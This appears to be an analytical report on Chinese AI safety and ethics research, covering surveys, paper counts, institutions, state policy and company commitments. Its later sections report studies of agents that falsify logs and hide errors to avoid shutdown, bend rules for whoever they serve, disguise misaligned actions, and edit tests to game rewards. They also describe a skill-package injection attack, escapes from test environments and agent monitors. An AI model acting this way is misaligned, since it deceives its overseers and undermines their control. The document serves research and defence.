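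Such grants could also harm the people they were meant to help. Someone told Labenz that some people in China see AI safety as a Western scheme to hold the country back, though Labenz met nobody who seemed to believe it. That theory would be much easier to believe if a Beijing group depended on money from shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI, the main American rivals of China's laboratories. Exchanges of papers and visits carry less of this risk, and Labenz thinks they have already helped spread safety ideas in China.

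A new hub at Tsinghua University avoids some of these problems. Labenz attended its launch in July, where speakers named Constellation and LISA as models and said they wanted to send students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing. Because the hub is part of a state university, it can work with foreign universities under the exception in the Overseas NGO Law. It could give the graduate in Beijing colleagues and a place to work, but only if the university approved the idea and admitted the graduate.

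## Limits on studying AI's social effects, and what engineers say about them

Engineers at Chinese universities and companies have salaries, unlike independent researchers, so money alone cannot explain which questions they leave unstudied. Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells face recognition to the police. The engineer suspects that the system misidentifies members of one ethnic minority more often than other people, and wonders how many of them the police have stopped by mistake, but never looks into it.

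There are at least four possible reasons why an engineer has not studied AI's social effects. A manager may have forbidden the study. The engineer may expect trouble even though nobody has forbidden it. The study may be safe but not count toward the engineer's next appraisal. Or the engineer may think that questions about policing belong to lawyers and officials. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, because they see only that no study has appeared.

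### How to tell the reasons apart

A ban usually leaves evidence, such as a written instruction, a deleted article or a colleague who remembers the order. Fear is harder to document, but frightened people will probably speak more freely when nobody can identify them or after they move abroad. They may also study the same problem in a foreign setting instead of a Chinese one.

If engineers neglect AI's social effects because studying them isn't rewarded, we would expect them to neglect politically harmless questions too, such as whether a hiring program favours graduates of famous universities. We would also expect grants or promotions to change what they study, as with safety research. If engineers instead see the subject as someone else's job, we would expect other people in China to be studying it, and engineers to turn it down even when offered time and money.

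Lambert's two explanations for researchers' silence, humility and upbringing, could both be true of the same person. An engineer who learned as a student that policing was a risky subject may sincerely say ten years later that it lies outside an engineer's field.

### Who has got into trouble

The best-documented cases of suppression concern scholars and workers rather than AI engineers. For example, the authorities suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, who teaches law. Censors also removed an essay in which Lao complained that the government, the public and the young were all unwelcoming to intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Zhu (2022) quotes the essay in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* while asking why Chinese scholars write so little about AI scandals at home.

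Critics of delivery apps had more freedom. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2022), officials probably did not order the 2020 magazine article on delivery riders that influenced the recommendation rules. But the article criticised an industry that the government was about to crack down on, and regulators later fined the delivery company Meituan $530 million. The riders had less freedom. Labour was therefore not a banned subject, but the state's tolerance depended on who was speaking and whom they criticised. An engineer at a delivery company who wanted to publish data on accidents would probably have had more to fear from the employer than from the censors.

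Engineers did protest publicly about one labour issue, their own hours. In 2019 Chinese tech workers used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. According to Science for the People's *Why the 996.ICU Movement Must Not Be Forgotten in the United States*, the party newspaper People's Daily also criticised these hours and suggested that labour inspectors should step in, while technology executives defended them. So engineers will speak up about a social problem that affects them, at least when the target is a company. Long hours may also be a non-political limit on studying AI's social effects, since a person who works 72 hours a week has little time for unrewarded research.

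People can criticize even surveillance when a company seems responsible for it. In 2018, users of the social network Weibo attacked the AI company Megvii over a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in school. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) reports that the education ministry responded by announcing that it would regulate AI in education. In Open Data China's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice China Report* (2022), interviewees likewise understood data justice mainly as a conflict with big platforms, and worried less about the government's use of data. The report's popular examples are price discrimination, delivery algorithms and the pandemic health pass, which was a state system, so discussion of the state was not entirely off limits.

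No official in these cases stopped an AI engineer from studying surveillance, minorities or censorship. That is weak evidence that engineers are free to study these topics, because fear could keep them from proposing such studies at all. The ethics committees that the 2026 rules require could eventually provide better evidence, if they publish which projects they reject and why.

### What people write about AI ethics

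Chinese discussion of AI ethics is large and often critical, but some subjects hardly come up. Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied the social media platforms WeChat, where people and organisations can publish articles, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and computer science students. They searched both for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020, removed advertisements and plain news reports, and classified 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers by hand.

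Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47% of the WeChat articles, and people and organisations in the technology industry wrote 18%. The most active industry account belonged to a research institute run by the internet company Tencent. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65% of the answers, and people who gave an industry background wrote 16%. About 27% of the WeChat articles stressed AI's risks and 7% stressed its benefits. Among the Zhihu answers, about 39% stressed risks and 19% stressed benefits. Most of the remaining articles and answers weighed both or gave no verdict.

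WeChat authors and Zhihu users worried about different things. WeChat authors most often raised responsibility for harm, privacy and bias, each of which made up 16% to 18% of their concerns. On Zhihu, privacy made up only 3% of concerns and jobs 12%. One Zhihu user pointed out that AI could benefit humanity as a whole without benefiting every individual, since automation would concentrate wealth. People evidently still discuss inequality despite the unwritten contract Afra Wang describes, under which companies leave the subject to the state.

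WeChat authors took most of their examples of bias from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men and a Google product that labelled dark-skinned people as apes. The only Chinese examples of discriminatory use concerned shopping platforms that charged different customers different prices. Authors also discussed some other harms in China. Du Junfei, a sociologist, described old people who could not use the health pass, and a family that had to carry a 94-year-old woman to a bank for a facial recognition check.

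Mao and Shi-Kupfer could study only posts that remained online, and censors may have deleted others before the search. Some surviving posts may come from people whom officials recruited to guide opinion. The search terms also missed posts that discussed facial recognition without mentioning AI ethics. On WeChat, they found no non-governmental organisation that specialised in AI governance, which fits the difficulty of founding one in China.

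Zhu read and classified 262 academic articles published between 2011 and 2020, nearly all of them in 2020. They came from a search of China's main journal database, limited to journals in the country's leading social science index. Privacy came up in 99 articles, equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88, so the common claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy describes these authors poorly.

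Of the 262 articles, 120 mentioned a real AI scandal. Google appeared 41 times and Facebook 32 times. The most frequently named Chinese companies were ByteDance (8 mentions), the dating app Momo (7) and the search company Baidu (5). The articles contained very little about systems the government had started, such as surveillance cameras or social credit, a group of schemes that record and rate the conduct of people and companies. Zhu's list of concerns does not include the treatment of China's ethnic minorities.

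The wording was also cautious. Very few authors used the word "freedom", even when they described people losing some of it, and they discussed AI surveillance as a privacy issue. When they wrote about manipulated public opinion, they blamed terrorists or hostile foreign powers. Researchers outside China use cautious wording too, as in the computer vision papers that call people "objects".

Zhu suggested that scholars may avoid Chinese cases to stay out of controversy, or that journals may reject articles that discuss them, but did not test either idea. Scholars may also have chosen the scandals at Google and Facebook because these were internationally known and appear in the English literature that Chinese scholars read. But this does not explain why they passed over Chinese cases that the press had already covered, such as a headband that monitored schoolchildren's brainwaves.

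Only 7 of the 262 articles in Zhu's study had an author from the hard sciences. This fits the idea that engineers see ethics as someone else's job, but the method exaggerates their absence. Zhu searched social science journals and left out conference papers, while AI engineers publish much of their work at conferences, often in English. The sample could therefore miss a Chinese engineer who had written ten papers on biased algorithms.

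*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, has a wider scope. Jiang collected 844 journal articles by researchers in China and 598 by researchers in the EU, published between 2015 and 2024, including articles from science journals. The language model GPT-4o-mini answered yes or no to whether each article discussed each topic on a fixed list. Jiang then labelled 78 of the articles by hand and used those labels to correct the model's answers.

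Authors in both regions often discussed privacy and human autonomy. Those in China paid more attention to security and to AI that people cannot control, while those in the EU paid more attention to transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Chinese articles discussed fairness, privacy and transparency more often after 2020, but used the term "human rights" less. Jiang suspects that the term is politically sensitive because Western governments criticise China's record. These scholars apparently discussed particular rights without the general label, as did the authors in Zhu's sample who avoided the word "freedom".

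Social scientists wrote 705 of the 844 Chinese articles (84%) and 271 of the 598 EU articles (45%). This is the best available sign that Chinese scientists and engineers leave the ethics of AI to others more than Europeans do. But part of the gap may be due to language. The Chinese articles came from a Chinese database, while the EU articles were in English and came from an international database of mostly well-known journals. Work on AI ethics that Chinese scientists published abroad would not have been counted.

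Jiang's study cannot show whether Chinese scholars avoid the most sensitive subjects, because its list of 13 issues omitted state surveillance and censorship. The model performed worst on recent Chinese articles, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.65 that Jiang treated as good. Small differences between the regions therefore deserve little weight. Jiang often attributes such differences to Confucian tradition or Western liberalism, but did not test those explanations against the alternative of political pressure.

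Chinese journalism on AI has a similar gap. Researchers who spent four years studying hundreds of news stories on WeChat wrote in Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, that AI had opened up space for critical reporting on work and private life. But journalists relied on interviews and field research, and very rarely tested an algorithm themselves, for instance by giving an image generator many different prompts to see whether it discriminates.

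Most people in China who write about AI's social effects therefore cannot test the systems themselves. Some are trying to narrow the gap between themselves and the people who can. In *Framing data inequality as an information justice lens*, Jia, Yan and Du (2026) interviewed 36 people, including some involved in designing algorithms, about inequality in algorithmic systems on the Chinese internet. Researchers can evidently still ask such questions in 2026, at least about the internet industry.

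### What engineers tell interviewers

After studying academic articles, Junhua Zhu interviewed algorithm designers and others in the industry. According to an account published by IIASA, a research institute in Austria where Zhu spent the summer of 2022, the meaning of fairness depends on the industry, so designers in healthcare and finance may define it differently. Zhu also concluded that users had no say in what counted as fair. The account does not give the number of interviews or quote any designers, so it is better evidence of Zhu's opinion than of theirs.

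Yishu Mao, who had co-written the study of WeChat and Zhihu, later studied tech workers' own discussions of AI ethics. *AI Ethics Made in China* (2021), a workshop notice from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describes the working paper on how the workers' interests, concerns and hopes relate to economic and social conditions in China. The notice gives no results. The premise, that a lack of rules had left ethical choices largely to companies and their programmers, is out of date because China's main AI regulations all came into force after the workshop.

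Some engineers have discussed the ethics of their work in public. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention a popular 2020 video in which a journalism student interviewed two young Megvii researchers on the subject. They also quote Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, who said that "High-tech itself makes no distinction between angels and demons". Many authors on WeChat similarly described AI as capable of both good and harm. This view can make the use of a technology seem like someone else's responsibility, although Tan also urged people to plan ahead so that AI benefits humanity.

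*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review of 161 studies, provides the broadest recent evidence but little about China, because only nine of the studies included participants from anywhere in Asia. In several of these, technically trained people were enthusiastic about progress and played down the importance of responsible AI, often because their employers put innovation first. In Di's 2023 comparison of Chinese and American tech workers, the Chinese workers seemed less concerned about privacy, partly because people in China more widely accepted the government's use of big data and facial recognition.

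That explanation is hard to distinguish from fear. An engineer who says that police cameras make the streets safer may believe it, may be saying it out of caution, or may never have heard a detailed case against the cameras. The studies of Chinese writing make the last possibility more plausible, since academic authors rarely discussed government cameras.

Di and Nishikawa's interviews suggest that many tech workers have principles of their own. In conflicts with an employer, workers commonly went along with the market, compromised their own ethics, or upheld ethical guidelines while criticising the company. How they used these responses differed between the countries. A worker who compromises has noticed the problem, so "it isn't my job" is less likely to be the full explanation.

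Engineers in the United States or Britain would recognize much of what Chinese engineers report. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review, most of them with Western participants, mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Practitioners described understaffed teams, deadlines that left time only for superficial checks, and colleagues who chose other work because it came with more resources. In studies from 2019 to 2022, some developers thought their work raised no responsible AI issues. A lack of reward is therefore enough to explain much of the neglect, even without the influence of the Chinese state.

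Awareness among practitioners in the reviewed studies has risen since then. More companies now have specialists in fairness or AI ethics and regular testing procedures. It is unclear whether Chinese companies have made the same change, because nobody has repeated the interviews there on a significant scale. Results from before 2025 are a poor guide to engineers' current views, because engineers have since seen DeepSeek succeed and the first rules on AI companions take effect.

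Political limits could also affect engineers who are not afraid. According to the review, companies in the early studies often tested for bias only after outsiders had complained. In the United States, those outsiders include journalists, campaigners and academics who test products themselves. China has fewer independent groups, and its journalists rarely test algorithms, so engineers there may receive fewer complaints about bias, and their managers may have less reason to assign anyone to the problem.

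Public complaints can lead to regulation in China too. After scandals over shopping and travel sites that charged users different prices according to their past behaviour, the government banned the practice. Engineers then had to avoid it whatever they thought of its ethics. But those complaints were about companies, and people stopped by the police after a false match are much less able to complain publicly.

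### How far the first-hand accounts hold up

Accounts by people in the field are testimony, and they often describe a small and unusual group. Lambert may well be right that Chinese laboratories have fewer researchers with opinions on AI's social risks than American ones, but that does not mean Chinese technology workers in general are indifferent. People with an industry background wrote about a sixth of the Zhihu answers, and Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek published an essay on how AI might divide society. The laboratories' staff may also be less interested in such questions than engineers elsewhere, since they chose jobs building more capable models.

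Nathan Labenz heard that Chinese academics found the scenario *AI 2027* "too political", but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that the scenario was dangerous to discuss or merely that it was unscholarly, and an American computer science professor might use the same words for the second reason. Only a follow-up question could show which meaning the Chinese academics intended, and Labenz's promise of anonymity at least made an honest answer easier.

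In a 2023 online discussion of AI safety, one Chinese participant argued that speeches would never build the field, and that people would take it seriously once researchers with doctorates could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year doing technical work on alignment. Another wrote that talk of altruism puts Chinese people off, because they want to earn money and work in an exciting field. The claim about pay fits Corvino's later finding that interested graduates in Beijing could find almost no jobs, but nobody has measured whether higher salaries bring people in. The claim about altruism is one person's generalisation about Chinese people, and no survey covered here asked about it.

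If the participant who stressed pay is right, pay would probably also influence whether engineers study social questions. A company that paid engineers well to find out whether its hiring software was fair would attract some of them. Good pay would not help with studying the police cameras, since the company's largest customer might object to the results.

### What students and the public say

In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's AI engineers. They recruited respondents on online forums open only to each university's own students and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each (up to $2.80). The sample includes students of all subjects, so it shows the climate in which future engineers study rather than what engineers think.

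Corvino and Li compared the answers with American polls by Ipsos and Rethink Priorities. The wording sometimes differed, so only large gaps mean much.

| Statement | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults | American poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more good than harm | 80% | 35% | Ipsos, 2022 |
| Support for a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
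| Little or no worry about AI's effect on daily life | 49% | 72% | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |

The students were much more optimistic about AI's effect on society than American adults, but less relaxed about its effect on their own lives. Comparing students with the general public exaggerates some differences, because young and educated people may see AI differently in any country. But in a 2022 Ipsos poll of the general public, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed.

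The largest share of the students, 27%, chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most. Existential risk came second, but only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. Misaligned AI came last in a list of possible causes of human extinction that included nuclear war and pandemics.

The students' choice of surveillance suggests that future engineers at the best universities did worry about it. If so, much of the silence among Chinese engineers must come from something between university and the workplace, whether fear, career pressure or the search for a job, rather than from seeing nothing wrong with surveillance. But the question did not specify who was doing the surveillance. A student could have been thinking of ByteDance's collection of personal data rather than police cameras, and concern about companies is much safer to express.

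Strong support for regulation is also compatible with the view that ethics is someone else's responsibility. Among the articles in Zhu's sample that made proposals, more recommended new laws than ethical principles. On WeChat, 31% of recommendations were for laws or standards. On Zhihu, the most common recommendation, at 28%, was that people should improve themselves and adapt, for example by learning programming. A young engineer who had absorbed both attitudes would expect the state to deal with AI's harms and individuals to cope with the rest, which leaves little for engineers to do as a profession.

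Older surveys by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by the AI scientist Zeng Yi, had similar results. About 27% of its Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for every large model used in social services. People can want rules and still be very enthusiastic about the technology. Support for regulation is also common in the United States, where 82% of respondents to one poll favoured it.

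All of these figures predate the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Opinions on AI's benefits and dangers may have changed a lot since then.

### Would an engineer tell an interviewer?

Corvino and Li warn that respondents may give the answer they think the authorities want. Although the survey was anonymous, students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and WeChat accounts in China are linked to real identities. The students' strong support for government regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched official policy. Their support may be sincere, since many Americans also want regulation, but the 85% figure could be too high.

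The effect of politeness on interviews is harder to predict. A Chinese engineer talking to a visiting American safety researcher may express more concern about AI risk than they feel, out of courtesy or in the hope of collaborating later. The same engineer might play down the harms of Chinese surveillance to avoid embarrassing the country in front of a foreigner. Interviews by foreigners could therefore overstate engineers' interest in loss of control and understate their interest in social questions, which is close to what many people believe China's real priorities are.

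Engineers outside China also have reasons to hold back. An American engineer may worry about a confidentiality agreement or a manager's reaction, or may express concern for fairness because that is the polite answer in San Francisco. Both groups' answers can therefore be biased, but the worst possible consequences differ, since the US government is unlikely to delete an American's post criticising police cameras.

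The list experiment, a survey method for sensitive subjects, would suit this problem. Researchers randomly divide engineers into two groups and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a weekend this month". The other group sees the same four and a fifth, "I have avoided a research topic for political reasons". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.3, about 30% of the engineers have avoided a topic, and nobody can tell which ones.

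The method needs large samples. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement, a sample of 98 people, as many as Di and Nishikawa interviewed, would give a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points, so a result of 30% could not be distinguished from zero. With 1,028 people, the size of the student survey, the margin would be about 12 points. Researchers could repeat the experiment with "because it would not help my career" and "because it is not an engineer's job" in place of the political reason, and could also run it in the United States. Some engineers would still distrust the promise of anonymity, and a Chinese university might hesitate to approve the question.

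## How much safety research China produces, and whether the state now promotes it

Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier safety than they did three years ago. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted an average of 6 papers a month between April and October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. It later counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes.

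The last two figures each cover a single month, and monthly output varies, partly because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. A running total is steadier. AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. About 130 date from the first 13 months, which leaves about 570 for the next 19, or 30 a month. So output roughly doubled after spring 2024, and it has probably kept growing, even if April 2026 was an unusually good month.

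This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that Chinese conditions keep engineers away from safety research altogether. It has little bearing on societal research, because Concordia AI set out to count work on frontier risks, not topics such as police cameras.

### How Concordia AI counts

Concordia AI counts both preprints and published papers if Chinese authors contributed substantially. The papers must also study frontier models, which here means large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. The count includes work on attacks that bypass a model's restrictions, watermarking and deepfake detection, but excludes work on protecting model weights from theft and on autonomous weapons.

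Concordia AI identifies the main research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, since those authors usually guided the work. In the 2024 report, it counted a group as "key" if at least one member was listed in one of those positions on three or more papers.

These choices affect the trend. A professor who studied attacks on small language models in 2023 and now studies the same attacks on large ones is newly included in the count. The number of key groups depends even more on the definition. It fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, even as the number of papers rose quickly, because Concordia AI had raised its threshold for inclusion. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. If the threshold is still three papers, some groups will have met it only because the whole field now publishes more.

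Most of the safety research in these counts is not about censorship, though some of it also serves the content rules. A paper on watermarking, for example, may help a company comply with the labelling duty. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, which the 2024 report lists, tests models for harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony. But the same laboratory's SALAD-Bench, on the same list, has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

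"Chinese" is also a loose label. One of the 11 groups in 2024 belonged to Microsoft's research arm in Asia. Another was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, where researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work.

The biggest problem is that the total number of Chinese papers on large models is missing. Safety papers rose from 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. If the total rose from 1,000 to 1,600 over the same period, to use invented figures, safety's share stayed at about 3.6% and the increase shows only that the whole field grew. If the total rose to just 1,200, safety's share reached almost 5%, a real shift towards safety. Without the actual totals, the counts show that more safety research exists, but not that Chinese engineers have become more likely to choose it. Comparing China with the United States would also require an American count made by the same method, including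 the same decisions about small models and watermarking.

### Agents that hide what they did

Many of the recent papers are about AI agents. AI Safety in China attributes much of this interest to OpenClaw, an agent tool that spread quickly in China early in 2026 and alarmed the cybersecurity authorities.

Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile studied what they call toxic proactivity. They gave agents tasks that could be completed only by doing something malicious, then checked whether the agents abandoned the task or went ahead. Of the 10 frontier models they tested, 8 misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

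Two situations brought this out most. When an agent thought it might be shut down, it falsified logs and hid its errors to keep running. When it served a particular person or organisation, it bent the rules in that party's favour. Models that reasoned more deceived less, but they behaved no better, because they broke the rules more openly and gave reasons for doing so.

The 65% figure measures how often agents misbehave in situations where the researchers left no other way to finish the task. An agent that books train tickets will rarely face such a situation, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The finding about reasoning matters more, because it undermines the hope that smarter models will become safer on their own.

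A team at Fudan University led by the computer scientist Yang Min worked on a different problem, the time it takes to build good tests of agents. If a language model simulates the whole test environment, it may forget that the agent deleted a file ten steps earlier. Programming everything by hand avoids this but takes far longer. The team's system, AutoControl Arena, runs files, databases and tools as real code, so a deleted file stays deleted, while a language model writes the parts that can vary, such as the messages the agent receives from a colleague.

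When the team used this system to test agents, weaker ones caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. A tester who checks only whether the task appears to have succeeded could therefore rate a stronger agent as safer. The dean of a computer science department at a leading Chinese university led this frontier safety research.

Other projects are closer to product engineering. Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG monitors an agent, flags unsafe behaviour and diagnoses where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage might follow. The laboratory tested it on 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools, and reported that it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosis, though newer models have since replaced both. It released the monitor free in three sizes, all small enough to run cheaply, so a company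 selling agents could install it now.

The same is true of a system from Tianjin University that detects an agent's mistakes while the agent is working, contains the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. SkillJect, a paper by another team, shows why such defences are necessary. The team hid malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use, next to harmless-looking instructions. The attack worked 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for cruder attempts to insert the same instructions.

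The state, companies and safety researchers currently all have reason to support research on agents that exceed their instructions, because officials fear data leaks, managers fear angry customers and scientists fear loss of control. This shared interest helps to explain why the field is growing, and it suggests that topics only safety researchers support may be growing more slowly. Interpretability, which has less obvious commercial value, lagged in 2024, although Concordia AI pointed out that much Chinese interpretability work used smaller models and so fell outside its count.

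### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its neighbours

About one in ten of the papers has a co-author from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would be five or six a month at the April 2026 rate. The government backs the laboratory, so the state is paying for a noticeable part of Chinese frontier safety research, even where the grant guides omit it.

In Graylin and colleagues' report on the 2026 Shanghai conference, Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models, because it trains large models itself. An outside tester usually sees only a model's answers, but a developer knows from experience where to look and can also study saved copies from different stages of training, examine the activity inside the network and check whether the model saw the test questions in advance.

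The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, which collects hundreds of benchmarks for language and image models so that researchers can compare successive generations. According to ChinaTalk, it released a dedicated safety platform called Shu'an this year.

The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratory develops models, sells services, depends on government support and may evaluate models that compete with its own. Alibaba has reason not to give an unreleased model to a rival, and the laboratory apparently can't require it to.

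Triolo thinks China is building a distributed network of institutions, as it has in semiconductors and biotechnology, and that foreign observers have spent too long looking for a Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. In Triolo's account, the parts of the network have begun to specialise. Shanghai builds much of the testing technology. In Beijing, a governance institute at Tsinghua University works on evaluation standards, and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones. CAICT and TC260 turn some of the results into benchmarks and standards, and CnAISDA links many of these bodies together.

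There is a good case for this reading, because the institutions exist, they publish, and their staff attended the same workshops in July. But the division of labour seen at a conference may be less orderly in practice, since overlapping bodies in China also compete for money and influence. No member of the network can block a model's launch on safety grounds. Triolo accepts this and says the remaining task is to turn the network's strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation.

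The local record is also a reason for caution. Shanghai and Beijing each set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in 2024, but according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, there had been no further news of the Shanghai laboratory's activities.

### What the state has done

TC260 announced a working group on AI safety on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled the subject alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory became chair. According to AI Safety in China, one of the four vice-chairs comes from CAICT and the other three come from cybersecurity or police bodies: the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security.

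At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary. They covered security grades for AI applications, assessments of organisations' security capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. They do not name deception or loss of control, though standards on agents and guardrails could cover both. The group is also responsible for proposing a new system of standards, which will be a better guide to its intentions than the chair's opening speech.

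In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI safety benchmark, which added a category for frontier safety covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added categories for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. CAICT had narrowed its published tests in 2025, and on paper the new version reversed that.

The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark. Early results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. Few generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect after three years in which regulators wrote rules for chatbots' output but very few for their actions.

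Participation in CAICT's AI safety evaluations is voluntary. Companies register, and CAICT tests their models and issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In 2025, CAICT tested 15 coding models and rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the safest category. Most of the results in its report are anonymous, which probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also means that customers cannot tell which models to avoid and that developers lose little by ignoring a bad score.

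The most prominent sign of support came from Xi Jinping, who opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026. In the English text of the speech (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January he had used the term about future technologies in general.

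Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that safety was the second of Xi's four main points, whereas it used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks or in a list with other governance topics. Lu thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind, and take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier.

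Officials read such speeches closely, and a professor can quote one in a grant application, but Xi announced no money for safety research. He promised 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for developing countries. Arcesati expects the speech to lead either to faster technical research or to tighter control of the industry. The State Council had already leaned towards regulation on 29 June, when a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on model releases.

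Chinese researchers were already publishing nearly 15 safety papers a month before TC260 issued its first framework in September 2024, and about 36 a month before the working group, the wider benchmark or Xi's speech, so none of these can have started the growth. Researchers seem to have moved first, probably because large models had become the most interesting topic in computer science and their failures were easy to study. The state was already supporting this work by funding most universities, but only later created committees and slogans specifically for safety.

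The state now promotes frontier safety research, mainly by giving it official status. It has done less to direct new money to this research, as the NSFC's 2026 guide for next-generation AI showed. A topic on deception or alignment in next year's guide would be better evidence of a change in priorities than another speech.

### What companies promised and what they published

A group of Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the end of 2024 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025), before most of these official steps. Thirteen companies signed a second set, on AI agents, in February 2026.

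The published record did not improve much at first. The SemiAnalysis review of 857 Chinese models, going back to 2021, found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, and just 9 models had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted even modest evidence, such as a test of toxic output, but not general statements that a company had tested its model.

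The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because a company may release many versions of one model and some of the 857 models date from years when hardly anyone published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three main dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control). This finding is more telling because it doesn't depend on old or minor models.

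Several companies changed course in the autumn. Thorbecke lists the main steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before.
- DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
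- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

A staged release makes sense for open-weight models because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Holding some of the weights back lets a developer watch for problems before it loses all control of the model. A drawback for the company is that this also delays the publicity a full release brings.

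ByteDance's step may last longer because it involves staff. In October, its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for model alignment and preparedness, according to an internal email cited in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department began a global search for 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams get.

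Ten posts is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size. But none of them existed in September, and they offer the graduate in Beijing who suspects that models could cooperate against their testers far better equipment than a university can. Outsiders may later be able to check the promise about computing power from the size of the experiments the team publishes.

### Reward hacking, a problem companies can't ignore

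Chinese companies pay attention to one safety problem, reward hacking, without any rule or promise requiring it. Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its trainers intended. For example, a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to edit the tests instead of writing good programs. Customers won't want an agent that does this, so companies have a commercial reason to work on the problem.

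DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking in agents, and Concordia AI covered its methods in October. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on how to reward coding agents reliably and concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched". The team thinks it results from training a system hard on any imperfect measure of what people want. That is close to the central worry of frontier safety researchers, and the Qwen team reached it while trying to improve a product.

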